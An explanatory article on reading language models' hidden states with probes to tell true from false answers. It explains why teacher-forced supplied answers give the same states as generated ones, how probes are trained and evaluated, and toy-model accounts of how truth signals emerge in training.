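# Reading a language model's internal state on answers it was given rather than generated

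## What is the difference between an answer a model is given and one it generates?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. A chatbot writes its replies by running such a program repeatedly, adding a word or a piece of a word each time. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can also record its intermediate computations, and many researchers use these recordings to tell true answers from false ones. Because this requires the weights, nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) with roughly 0.6 to 70 billion weights.

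Researchers often study a model's internal state on an answer they supplied themselves. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a decent model will write "Hartford". A researcher can type "Bridgeport" there instead, run the text through the model, and look at the numbers it computes on "Bridgeport". How useful those numbers are depends on how processing a supplied answer differs internally from generating one. The difference is smaller than most people would guess.

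### From text to hidden states

Models process text as tokens, each with an ID number. A token is a common word, a piece of a rarer one, a punctuation mark or a special marker. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), a guide to training models on their own output, shows a short exchange as a small Qwen model receives it, in which a user asks what 2+2 is and the assistant replies "4." The exchange takes 40 tokens. Two are the reply, with ID 19 for the digit and ID 13 for the full stop. The others contain the question, markers showing whose turn it is, and a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation). The system prompt and its markers take up 21 of the 40 tokens, though nobody in the example wrote it. The chat template, a script that turns a list of messages into one string, adds it by default.

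A forward pass is one run of tokens through the model. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step first adds information from the vectors at other positions (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, 2026). For example, the vector for "Connecticut" can then include the information that the question is about a capital. A small network then processes each position separately and adds its own result. A hidden state is the vector that a layer outputs at one position. Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers, so a 40-token text produces about 3.5 million numbers.

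The model uses the last layer's state at the final position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. After the Connecticut question, "Hartford" might have a probability of 0.9 and "Bridgeport" 0.001. Sampling means picking a token from this distribution. The pick is usually partly random, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that when the "temperature" setting is 0, the program always takes the most probable token.

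The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model on it to get the distribution for the next token. Only the new token has to go through the layers, because a cache holds what the model needs from the earlier ones. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes this step in detail. So a model that has just generated "Hartford" then processes "Hartford" much as it processed the question, and the word gets hidden states at every layer. Only the last token of a reply, usually an end marker, may not be processed, because generation stops there.

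### Putting an answer in

A generated answer is text that the model sampled itself, one token at a time. A supplied answer is text that someone else placed in the input, so the model processes it but did not choose it.

The standard way to process a supplied answer is teacher forcing, a technique from training. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a 2021 textbook, describes it for a network learning to translate English into French. At each step, the network receives the correct French words so far ("Ils", "regardent"), regardless of what it would have predicted. The alternative is to feed the network its own predictions. Researchers studying hidden states also feed the model a fixed text, but they record its states instead of training it. For the Connecticut example, they run the question plus "Bridgeport" through the model and save the vectors on "Bridgeport". Just before that word, the model still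 computes a next-token distribution with "Hartford" far ahead, but the researchers ignore it.

Where the words go matters too. Chat models mark each speaker's turn with special tokens, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows how a marker at the end of the text opens the assistant's turn. A prefill is supplied text placed after that marker, in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it. In the example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a user asks for an answer in the data format JSON, and the assistant's message already contains an opening brace and the key "name". The model carries on from there. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the first pass over any prompt, which is a different thing.)

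### Why a replay gives the same states

In these models, a rule called the causal mask stops attention at each position from drawing on later ones. As *Attamba* (2024) describes it, the model adds zero to the attention score for every earlier position and minus infinity to the score for every later one before turning the scores into weights, so later positions get a weight of zero.

Now take the hidden state at position t in some layer. It depends on fixed weights and on the states one layer down, at positions 1 to t. Those depend on the layer below them, again at positions 1 to t, and so on to the bottom, where only the tokens are left. In symbols,

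h(ℓ, t) = F_ℓ(x₁, x₂, …, x_t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the state at layer ℓ and position t, the x's are the tokens, and F_ℓ is a function that training has fixed. The formula has no slot for where x_t came from. Sampling happens outside the forward pass: a program draws a token and hands the model its ID number, and it would hand over the same number if a researcher had typed the word.

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues explain in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) that a model's hidden states depend on the prompt and the response so far, and that anyone with the two strings can rebuild them by "forced decoding", another name for teacher forcing. The whole subject depends on this fact, and people who probe models have relied on it for years. Qasim and colleagues derive that the hidden states in turn determine the next-token distribution, "independent of how that state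 was produced". They also tested six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, generating 30 tokens with the usual cache and again while recomputing everything from scratch at each step. The two methods gave identical text every time.

In practice, "the same" means the same up to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. In an example from Thinking Machines, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250 when only three digits are kept. The order can depend on how many unrelated requests a server is handling. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared cached generation with full recomputation on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two methods' results differed enough to change the text. In 32-bit arithmetic, not one token changed over 600 maths problems per model, so the difference comes from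 the number format.

Rounding differences can matter more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a training system, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 the first time but to experts 2 and 8 on replay because of a minute numerical difference, so the computation is no longer quite the same. To prevent this, the system records the routing and replays it along with the tokens. Dense models don't have this problem because they don't route tokens between experts.

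A simple way to keep rounding from favouring either kind of answer is to record both with the same procedure. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) lets the model generate without recording its states, then records them in one teacher-forced pass over the prompt and the finished text. Supplied answers can go through the same kind of pass.

### What has to match

The formula also shows that a replay can go wrong if any token up to the position in question differs from the original, including tokens users never see. Developers who train models by reinforcement learning often run into this problem because their software has to re-run text that the model sampled earlier, and they have catalogued the failures.

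The same text can be made of different tokens. A model may generate "Hel" and then "lo", but if that output is saved as the string "Hello" and tokenized again, the tokenizer returns a single token for the whole word. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a post on training software, gives this example and also shows a model's compact JSON gaining extra spaces after a round trip through the chat template. Storing the token IDs instead of re-encoding the text avoids both problems.

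Reasoning text is a bigger hazard, because many recent models write long reasoning before they answer, and the answer's hidden states depend on all of it. LMSYS points out that the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete any reasoning that comes before the latest user message. A researcher who replays such a conversation from its saved messages may therefore give the model an answer without the reasoning behind it. Even an empty reasoning block changes the model's input, and Hugging Face found that Qwen3's template inserts one in the last assistant turn but drops it when a tool result follows.

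The system prompt and the chat roles must also match. "Bridgeport" has different states in the user's message ("Is it Bridgeport?") than as a prefill, because different tokens come before it. Temperature doesn't need to match, because it acts only after the model has computed the states.

The last condition is that nobody has altered the activations, which researchers often do. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), Luo, Peng and colleagues blocked later positions from attending to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". A classifier's prediction from the hidden states flipped for some answers and barely changed for others. The text of the questions and answers was the same in both runs, but the intervention had changed the function F.

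When all this holds, a model computes the same hidden states for a supplied copy of an answer as for the generated original, with no separate mode of computation for text it wrote. The two cases differ in which strings the model processes. Sampling mostly produces strings that are likely under the model in that context, while a researcher can supply anything, including answers the model would generate once in a million tries. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) shows that chat-trained models do react differently to text they generated, but by the formula, that difference can come only from the tokens themselves and how well they fit the model's predictions.

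### Just before the answer, and on it

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property of the text from a model's hidden states. CH-Wang and colleagues, for instance, had people mark where summaries by Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, strayed from the source article. They then trained probes to flag those places from the hidden state on each token.

The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, or AUC for short. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe gives two true answers 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. The true answer scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1.0.

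One of the two most important positions for a probe is the last token before the answer begins. The hidden state there produces the distribution from which the answer will come, so it can carry information about how the answer is likely to turn out. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) took the state on the last prompt token for 444 programming tasks and found that a probe could use it to predict whether the model's first attempt would work. Prompt length may explain part of this result, since it also predicted success better than chance, so the paper ran a second version with the linear effect of length removed from the states.

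However, the before-answer state is the same vector whether "Hartford" or "Bridgeport" follows, so any probe that reads it must give both answers the same score. Orgad, Toker and colleagues make this point in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), noting that one prompt can lead to several sampled answers, some right and some wrong, and that the state at the end of the prompt can't be used to tell them apart. Existing probes often give a verdict anyway. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found them assigning confident labels to words like "the", "city" and "of" before the sentence had made a claim, so those labels did not track the truth of the finished sentence.

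The other position is on the answer itself, where the model has processed the deciding word. Orgad and colleagues compared the two positions on generated answers. With Mistral-7b-Instruct on trivia questions, a probe at the end of the question reached an AUC of 0.76, and a probe on the exact answer tokens ("Hartford", without the words around it) reached 0.85. The gap was wider on maths problems (0.72 against 0.92) and narrower with Llama 3-8b-Instruct on trivia (0.77 against 0.83). These are small models from 2023 and 2024. The higher figures may also reflect how hard the question is as well as whether the answer is right, because the state on the answer can include information from everything before it through attention. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for question difficulty, and supplied answers make that comparison easy to set up.

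### Represented truth and produced truth

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Connecticut, outputs "Bridgeport". The truth or falsity of what a model outputs is its produced truth, and here the output is false. A researcher then supplies "Hartford" and "Bridgeport", each after the same question, and records the model's hidden states on each answer. A probe trained on other questions scores "Hartford" 0.8 and "Bridgeport" 0.3. If the probe does as well over many questions, the hidden states carry information about which answers are true. That information is called represented truth. It differs from produced truth in this example because the probe scores the correct answer higher, even though the model output the wrong one.

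A model may also write "Hartford" when no trained probe can separate it from "Bridgeport," though a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing. "Represented" means only that a classifier can extract the information from the model's activations, whether or not the model's later computation uses it. A supplied answer has no produced truth, so if a researcher typed "Bridgeport," the answer is false but the mistake isn't the model's.

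## How is a reading taken, and what does supplying the answer make possible?

A reading is the score a probe gives to a model's hidden state as the model processes an answer. Many researchers take readings on answers the model generates, but then they are limited to what it generates. If they supply the answers instead, they can choose both whether an answer is true and whether the model would have generated it.

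| | The model would often write it | The model would almost never write it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Hartford" as the capital of Connecticut | "Volvo Buses" as the maker of the Volvo B58 |
| False | "BMW" as the maker of the Volvo B58 | "Paris" as the capital of Connecticut |

The Volvo example comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The model's samples included "Volvo", which counts as correct, but never "Volvo Buses".

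Sampling rarely produces the cases in the right-hand column. An answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong, so the researchers had no true answer to compare with the false ones until they supplied one.

"Hartford" is the least informative of the four, because a high score there could reflect either its truth or its high probability. "BMW" is false but the model favours it, so if a probe gives it a low score, the probe isn't just repeating the output probabilities. "Volvo Buses" is the reverse case, a true answer to which the model assigns very little probability.

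Obviously false answers such as "Paris" help researchers test what a probe responds to. If a probe gives "Volvo Buses" a high score, it may be giving high scores to anything surprising. Researchers can check by supplying false answers that are just as improbable. If those score low, surprise can't explain the high score.

The mix of training answers also affects what a probe learns, and Gekhman and colleagues describe two problems it can cause. If the false answers are invented ones that the model would never write, likelihood separates them from the true answers about as well as truth does, so the probe may learn likelihood. If all the answers are the model's own, the true ones come mostly from questions it can answer and the false ones from questions it can't, so the probe may learn to recognise questions the model can answer. To avoid both problems, they used questions that the model answered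 correctly at temperature 0, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the model at a high temperature. They didn't test whether their probe would have had either problem without this precaution.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, tested how much the mix of training pairs matters. They measured which options four models of 4 to 14 billion parameters preferred on multiple-choice questions, then trained probes to score correct answers above wrong ones. They trained some probes only on pairs in which the model strongly preferred the correct answer, and others only on pairs in which it strongly preferred the wrong one. The baseline was to pick the option whose words had the highest average log-probability. On the same unseen questions, the first group beat this baseline and the second fell below it in all twelve combinations of model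 and dataset.

They also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, with the model's preference as the only label. On school science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B still picked the correct answer 78% of the time, against 50% for the baseline. So a probe that has learned a model's preferences can look like a truth detector as long as those preferences are mostly right. The failure of the second group is harder to interpret, because pairs in which the model prefers the wrong answer come largely from questions it can't answer, and its states may contain little information about the truth.

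### From answers to hidden states

The procedure starts with questions whose answers are short and easy to check. Gekhman and colleagues asked who someone's spouse is, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They chose these because each has only one answer, which is hard to guess.

False answers can come from the model's own samples or from elsewhere. For *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues took wrong options from multiple-choice tests, randomly swapped details in descriptions, and had GPT-4-turbo write convincing falsehoods.

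Researchers then have to label each answer as correct or incorrect, but the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "NYC" and "New York City". Gekhman and colleagues found that exact string matching identified only 19% to 40% of the correct samples, depending on the type of question. They used a second language model as the judge instead and found it more than 99% accurate against human labels.

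Next, the researcher divides the questions into one group to train the probe, one to choose settings (the development set) and one for the final test. All the answers to a question must go into the same group. The researcher then runs each question and answer through the model and saves the hidden states. To make a supplied answer look generated, Gekhman and colleagues put it after the question with the same special tokens that would surround the model's own reply. They also tried putting the answer inside a request to check it, and the probe did about as well.

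The next choice is which token to take the reading from. For a bare answer such as "New Haven", it is usually the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole answer, whereas the first token, "New", could also begin "New London". Another option is to average the states over all the answer's tokens. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, compared these three methods on multiple-choice options and found that the last token worked best, followed by the average, with the first token well behind.

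In a longer answer, the last token may have little to do with the claim, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Orgad and colleagues define the exact answer tokens as those that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct, whatever text follows. Their trivia probe for Mistral-7b-Instruct had an AUC of 0.85 on the exact answer and 0.71 on the last token of the reply. Researchers usually use another language model to find the exact answer tokens. When Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o, it located them correctly about 97% of the time.

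Some researchers give the model a full statement and read its internal state at the closing full stop, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) did in *The Geometry of Truth*. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* criticises this practice for assuming that the model carries the relevant information to the end of the sentence.

Researchers also have to choose which layer to read. They don't know in advance which will work best, so they usually train one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on the development set. Choosing on the test questions would inflate the result, because the highest of many scores is partly due to chance. Gekhman and colleagues found that scores rose until about layer 11 or 12 of 32, then mostly levelled off, with a slight dip at the end.

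The last step, testing on unseen questions, matters because a hidden state has thousands of numbers, enough for a probe to fit almost any set of training labels. In a check by Gekhman and colleagues, a probe classified 99.9% of its training answers correctly but only 64.0% of the test answers, where guessing would get 50%. Classifiers given only the words, or only the model's initial vectors for them, also did very well in training but got 49% to 51% on the test, so the probe's 14 points above chance came from something the model had computed.

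Probes are less accurate on kinds of question they weren't trained on. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on unseen questions from that set but only 54% on eight other datasets. Training on more than 40 varied datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%. Most of this work used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023.

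### Two ways to fit a probe

A logistic probe turns a hidden state into a probability that the answer is true:

p(h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product w · h means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the function σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the w and b that minimise

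L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ)) ]

where the sum runs over the training answers, and yᵢ is 1 if answer i is true and 0 if it is false. A true answer adds 0.11 to the total if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1.

A difference-of-means probe needs no such search:

d = μ_true − μ_false, and s(h) = d · h

The vectors μ_true and μ_false are the average states of the true and false training answers, and d points from μ_false to μ_true. The score s(h) measures how far a new state lies in that direction. When the test answers resemble the training answers, a correction described by Marks and Tegmark also accounts for how the entries of the states vary together. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adds two alternatives: support vector machines, which fit the boundary with the widest gap between true and false states, and small neural networks.

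In this invented example, each state is only two numbers, and the training set has two questions, each with one true and one false answer.

| Question | Answer | True? | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | Yes | (4, 1) |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | No | (2, 2) |
| Capital of Texas | Austin | Yes | (6, 3) |
| Capital of Texas | Houston | No | (2, 4) |

The true answers average (5, 2) and the false ones (2, 3), so d = (3, −1). To score a new answer, multiply its first number by 3 and subtract the second. Now take three candidates for the capital of Connecticut:

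- Hartford, with state (4, 2), scores 3 × 4 − 2 = 10.
- New Haven, with state (3, 2), scores 3 × 3 − 2 = 7.
- Bridgeport, with state (3, 4), scores 3 × 3 − 4 = 5.

The probe ranks Hartford first, but it also needs a threshold to classify each answer as true or false. A natural choice is 8, the score of the point halfway between the two averages, (3.5, 2.5). Only Hartford scores above it. A logistic probe with w = (3, −1) and b = −8 would give the three candidates probabilities of 0.88, 0.27 and 0.05.

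Supplying one true and one false answer per question also means that anything both answers' states share, such as a component for how familiar the question is, cancels when the averages are subtracted. With sampled answers, that component wouldn't cancel, because easy questions would contribute most of the true answers and hard questions most of the false ones. For questions with several wrong options, Dingeto similarly subtracts their average state from the correct option's state, then averages these differences over all the questions.

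### Contrast pairs, and doing without labels

Both of these probes need training answers that someone has labeled true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that doesn't, Contrast-Consistent Search. It uses contrast pairs, each made of two copies of a yes-no question with opposite answers. For example, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) pairs "Cats are mammals. Yes." with "Cats are mammals. No." The method needs the model's internal states for both answers, whichever one the model would give, so the answers have to be supplied.

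The states in a pair differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. They then look for a probe that gives sensible probabilities to both halves of each pair:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ { [pᵢ(yes) − (1 − pᵢ(no))]² + min(pᵢ(yes), pᵢ(no))² }

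Here n is the number of pairs, pᵢ(yes) is the probability that the "Yes" version of question i is true, and pᵢ(no) is the probability that the "No" version is. Both are computed as σ(w · h + b), where h is now the state after the subtraction. The first squared term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation.

With the consistency loss alone, training could produce a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The second term, the confidence loss, prevents this by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a total of 0.25, and two of 0.9 give a total of 1.45.

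To answer a question, the method averages pᵢ(yes) and 1 − pᵢ(no) and outputs yes if the result is above 0.5. A probe that gets every answer backwards can have the same loss as a perfect one, so the loss alone doesn't determine which direction means yes. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both directions and reported the more accurate one, so they did make slight use of the labels.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models from 2022 or earlier, the method was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers, adjusted to give equal numbers of each label, were 67.2% accurate, and a logistic probe trained with labels was 83.7% accurate. The method also stayed accurate when the model's output got worse. With wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered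 questions at the start had a similar effect on the output, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the false answers.

The main objection is that any feature that reliably takes opposite values in the two halves of a pair would satisfy the loss, whether or not it tracks truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once the yes-no difference is removed, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. Results also depended on the random starting weights. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, solved this by recasting the search as a matrix problem with an exact solution, which performs about as well as the original method. This makes the search more reliable but doesn't establish which feature it has found.

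### Comparing answers to the same question

There are two ways to test a finished probe. An across-question test pools answers to many different questions and checks whether the true ones tend to score higher. A within-question test compares only answers to the same question. Its AUROC is

(1/|Q|) Σ_q [ (number of true-false pairs for q in which the true answer scores higher) / (number of true-false pairs for q) ]

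where Q is the set of questions with at least one true and one false answer, |Q| is how many there are, and q is one of them.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses a thought experiment to show why the difference matters. Suppose a model gets 95% of its answers right on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, and every answer to an easy question is scored 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. With equal numbers of each kind, the across-question AUROC is 0.95. But the score depends only on the question's difficulty, so it can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question, and the within-question AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

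Real probes do this too. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters attempt each question 32 times. They used probes to predict, about 15% of the way through the reasoning, whether the final answer would be right. Across questions, the average AUROC was 0.68 on school maths problems, 0.66 on competition maths and 0.72 on logic puzzles. Among attempts at the same question, it was only 0.55, 0.51 and 0.52.

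That is an early point in generated reasoning, so there is little reason to expect an equal drop on complete supplied answers. A probe on the state just before the final answer had a within-question AUROC between 0.48 and 0.92, depending on the model and the test. Still, a high across-question score is weak evidence that a probe can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

The within-question test is more lenient in one way, because it needs no threshold. Suppose the probe from the worked example scores two possible answers for the capital of Burkina Faso. Ouagadougou, with state (2, 1), gets 5, and Bobo-Dioulasso, with state (1, 2), gets 1. The probe ranks them correctly, but both scores are below the threshold of 8, so it would classify both answers as false.

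Comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove every shortcut either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. On 39 questions with both right and wrong sampled answers, a probe picked a right answer 34 times, compared with an average of 23 for random choice. But a selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line picked a right answer 35 times. Short supplied answers can carry fewer such clues, but true and false candidates should still match in length, format and type.

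### Ruling out a wrong answer

A model can represent "Paris" as a false answer for the capital of Connecticut because Paris is in France, without having learned anything about Hartford. So a probe's success at labeling single statements as false is little evidence that the model has learned the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues warn that this success may reflect only the model's uncertainty.

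Within-question scores can mislead in the same way if the wrong answers are too easy to rule out. Suppose a question has one right candidate and nine wrong ones. A probe gives seven of the wrong answers low scores and gives the other three candidates, including the right one, the same high score. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for the question is 8/9, or 0.89. But if the probe's scores were used to pick one answer, with ties broken at random, the pick would be right only a third of the time.

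The remedy is to include wrong answers that are hard to reject, and the model's own mistakes are a good source. On a question about the maker of the Volvo B58, Gekhman and colleagues compared a probe with three scores that used only output probabilities. The probe ranked "Volvo" above both "BMW engines" and "BMW". The other three ranked it above "BMW engines" but below "BMW".

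## Why would a model register whether a supplied answer is true?

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Some of that text is wrong, and its statements aren't labeled true or false. Yet probes can often distinguish true answers from false ones afterwards. One explanation is that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later call the Earth flat, so information about whether the text so far is accurate helps the model predict what comes next.

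If that is right, it makes sense that a model registers whether an answer it didn't write is true. People wrote nearly all the pretraining text, and the model processes all of it by teacher forcing, predicting each token from the supplied text rather than from its own output.

### Why checking the facts helps prediction

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call this idea the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis. They tested it on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were labeled certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual rate was 0.09%. This is weak evidence, because the labels describe events rather than claims. "The ministers did not sign the treaty" can be true, yet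 the signing would be labeled false.

Most of their work uses artificial data built so that the hypothesis holds. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an answer, another subject and another answer. With probability ρ, both answers are correct ("France Paris Japan Tokyo"). Otherwise both are random ("France Lima Japan Oslo"). True and false examples have the same style, so a model can tell them apart only if it has learned facts such as the capital of France.

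Consider the last token. A model that has memorised the capitals but ignores the first pair can do no better than give "Tokyo" a probability of about ρ every time. A model that checks the first pair can be almost certain of "Tokyo" after "France Paris" and spread its probability evenly after "France Lima". When there are many possible answers, checking reduces the average loss on that token by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

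bits. The saving is 1 bit if half the examples are true and only 0.08 bits if 99% are, so the incentive is small when false text is rare, but it doesn't disappear until there is none.

### How a small model does the check

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on this data and worked out its method from the weights. Attention averages a contribution from each token so far. A subject adds its correct answer and subtracts itself, so "France" contributes +Paris −France. An answer adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself, so "Paris" contributes +France −Paris. After "France Paris", these contributions cancel. After "France Lima", they add up to +Paris −France +Peru −Lima, where no terms cancel, so the resulting vector is longer after a false pair.

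A linear probe can't detect a vector's length directly, but the model then applies normalisation, a standard step that rescales every vector to the same length. The vector also has a component that marks the position in the sequence. This component starts out the same in both cases, but normalisation shrinks it more when the vector is longer. If every contribution has a strength of 1, the component ends up at about 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one, and a linear probe can detect this difference. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate the two cases in this model.

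After a true pair, the same rescaling magnifies the differences between the scores for possible answers, so the model becomes more confident in "Tokyo". After a false pair, "Tokyo" and "Paris" get equal scores and the distribution is flatter.

The model first learned the facts and only later began to use them to check the text. The links from subjects to answers formed first, and the links from answers back to subjects formed last. In a version with 512 subjects, 99% true examples and no fixed parts, the model memorised the answers within 1,000 training batches. At that stage it was almost certain of the correct answer even after a false pair. A probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and around then the model also became less confident after false pairs.

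### What carries over to larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested some of this on Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, using simple statements about the languages people speak. The correct completion of a statement was about 4.6 times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones. A linear probe separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. They also added the difference-of-means vector, multiplied by three, to the model's states at layer 11. This tended to make the correct completion more likely, even after false statements, which suggests that the model's later computation uses this information about truth.

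They then examined Pythia-6.9B, an older model whose developer, EleutherAI, published copies saved during training. Each test text had four statements. The first three were either all true or all false, and the probe had to classify them as one or the other. The third column shows how much more spread out the model's predictions were, as measured by entropy, after false statements than after true ones.

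| Training step | Correct completions | Extra entropy after false statements | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The truth signal again grows as the model learns facts, but without the long delay. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the delay is missing because a real model is trained on new facts throughout training. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. Training may well reward tracking truth in large models for the same reason, but the cancellation trick has been shown only in small ones.

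### Inferring the author

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose an earlier explanation that relies less on checking facts: models infer what kind of author wrote the text. Reliable sources such as the BBC and the New York Times share features, perhaps a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group such sources into a "truthful persona" and use it to predict what a source would say, including on topics the model has never seen that source cover.

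They tested this on Alpaca, a model from 2023, with questions about common misconceptions. A probe on the question alone could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that balances false alarms against missed cases) of about 65%. Alpaca had not answered yet, so the probe must have used something else, such as the question's style or a false assumption in it.

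Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca further on true answers, which raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. But "no" is often the right answer in this set of questions, and learning that pattern could explain part of the gain. On a second set of questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

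Their best evidence about training data comes from small models trained on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 or 1, and each equation began with the name of its author. In one version, two authors were reliable about nearly every operator and two about almost none. Probes could predict whether the model would answer truthfully, even for operators they hadn't been trained on. In another version, each author was reliable about different operators, and the probes were less accurate and their accuracy varied more from run to run. A general truth signal thus seems to need training text in which authors who are reliable on one topic tend to be reliable on others, as Ravfogel and colleagues also assume.

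Joshi and colleagues then probed the model's state at the equals sign, before any answer appeared. They could decode the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96% of the time, compared with 24% to 48% for the answers to unrelated operations. The small model apparently computed both answers, regardless of which author it was imitating. If large models do the same, a model that outputs a false answer may still have the true one available to compare with a supplied answer.

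### Consistency is not the same as truth

In the artificial world of Ravfogel and colleagues, the "true" answer is just the one that usually follows a subject in training. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed this difference in frequency by training models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one from an error generator. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions the generator could produce. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution half of the combined probability.

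When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution in 59% of pairs. When the errors all followed one false rule, the figure was 49%, so the model had no preference for the truth. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed a similar difference, at about 55% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with single-rule errors. In a variant where 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs. Another kind of single-rule error was an exception, as the model favoured the correct solution in 56% of pairs. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

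These are output probabilities rather than probe readings, but they suggest that a model could represent a widespread, consistent misconception much as it represents a fact if it learned both from the same text.

### Evidence from the question and from the answer

The check in the toy model compares an answer with its question. Luo and colleagues tested whether probes on real models depend on such a comparison. They used 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions, and took readings on answers the models had generated themselves.

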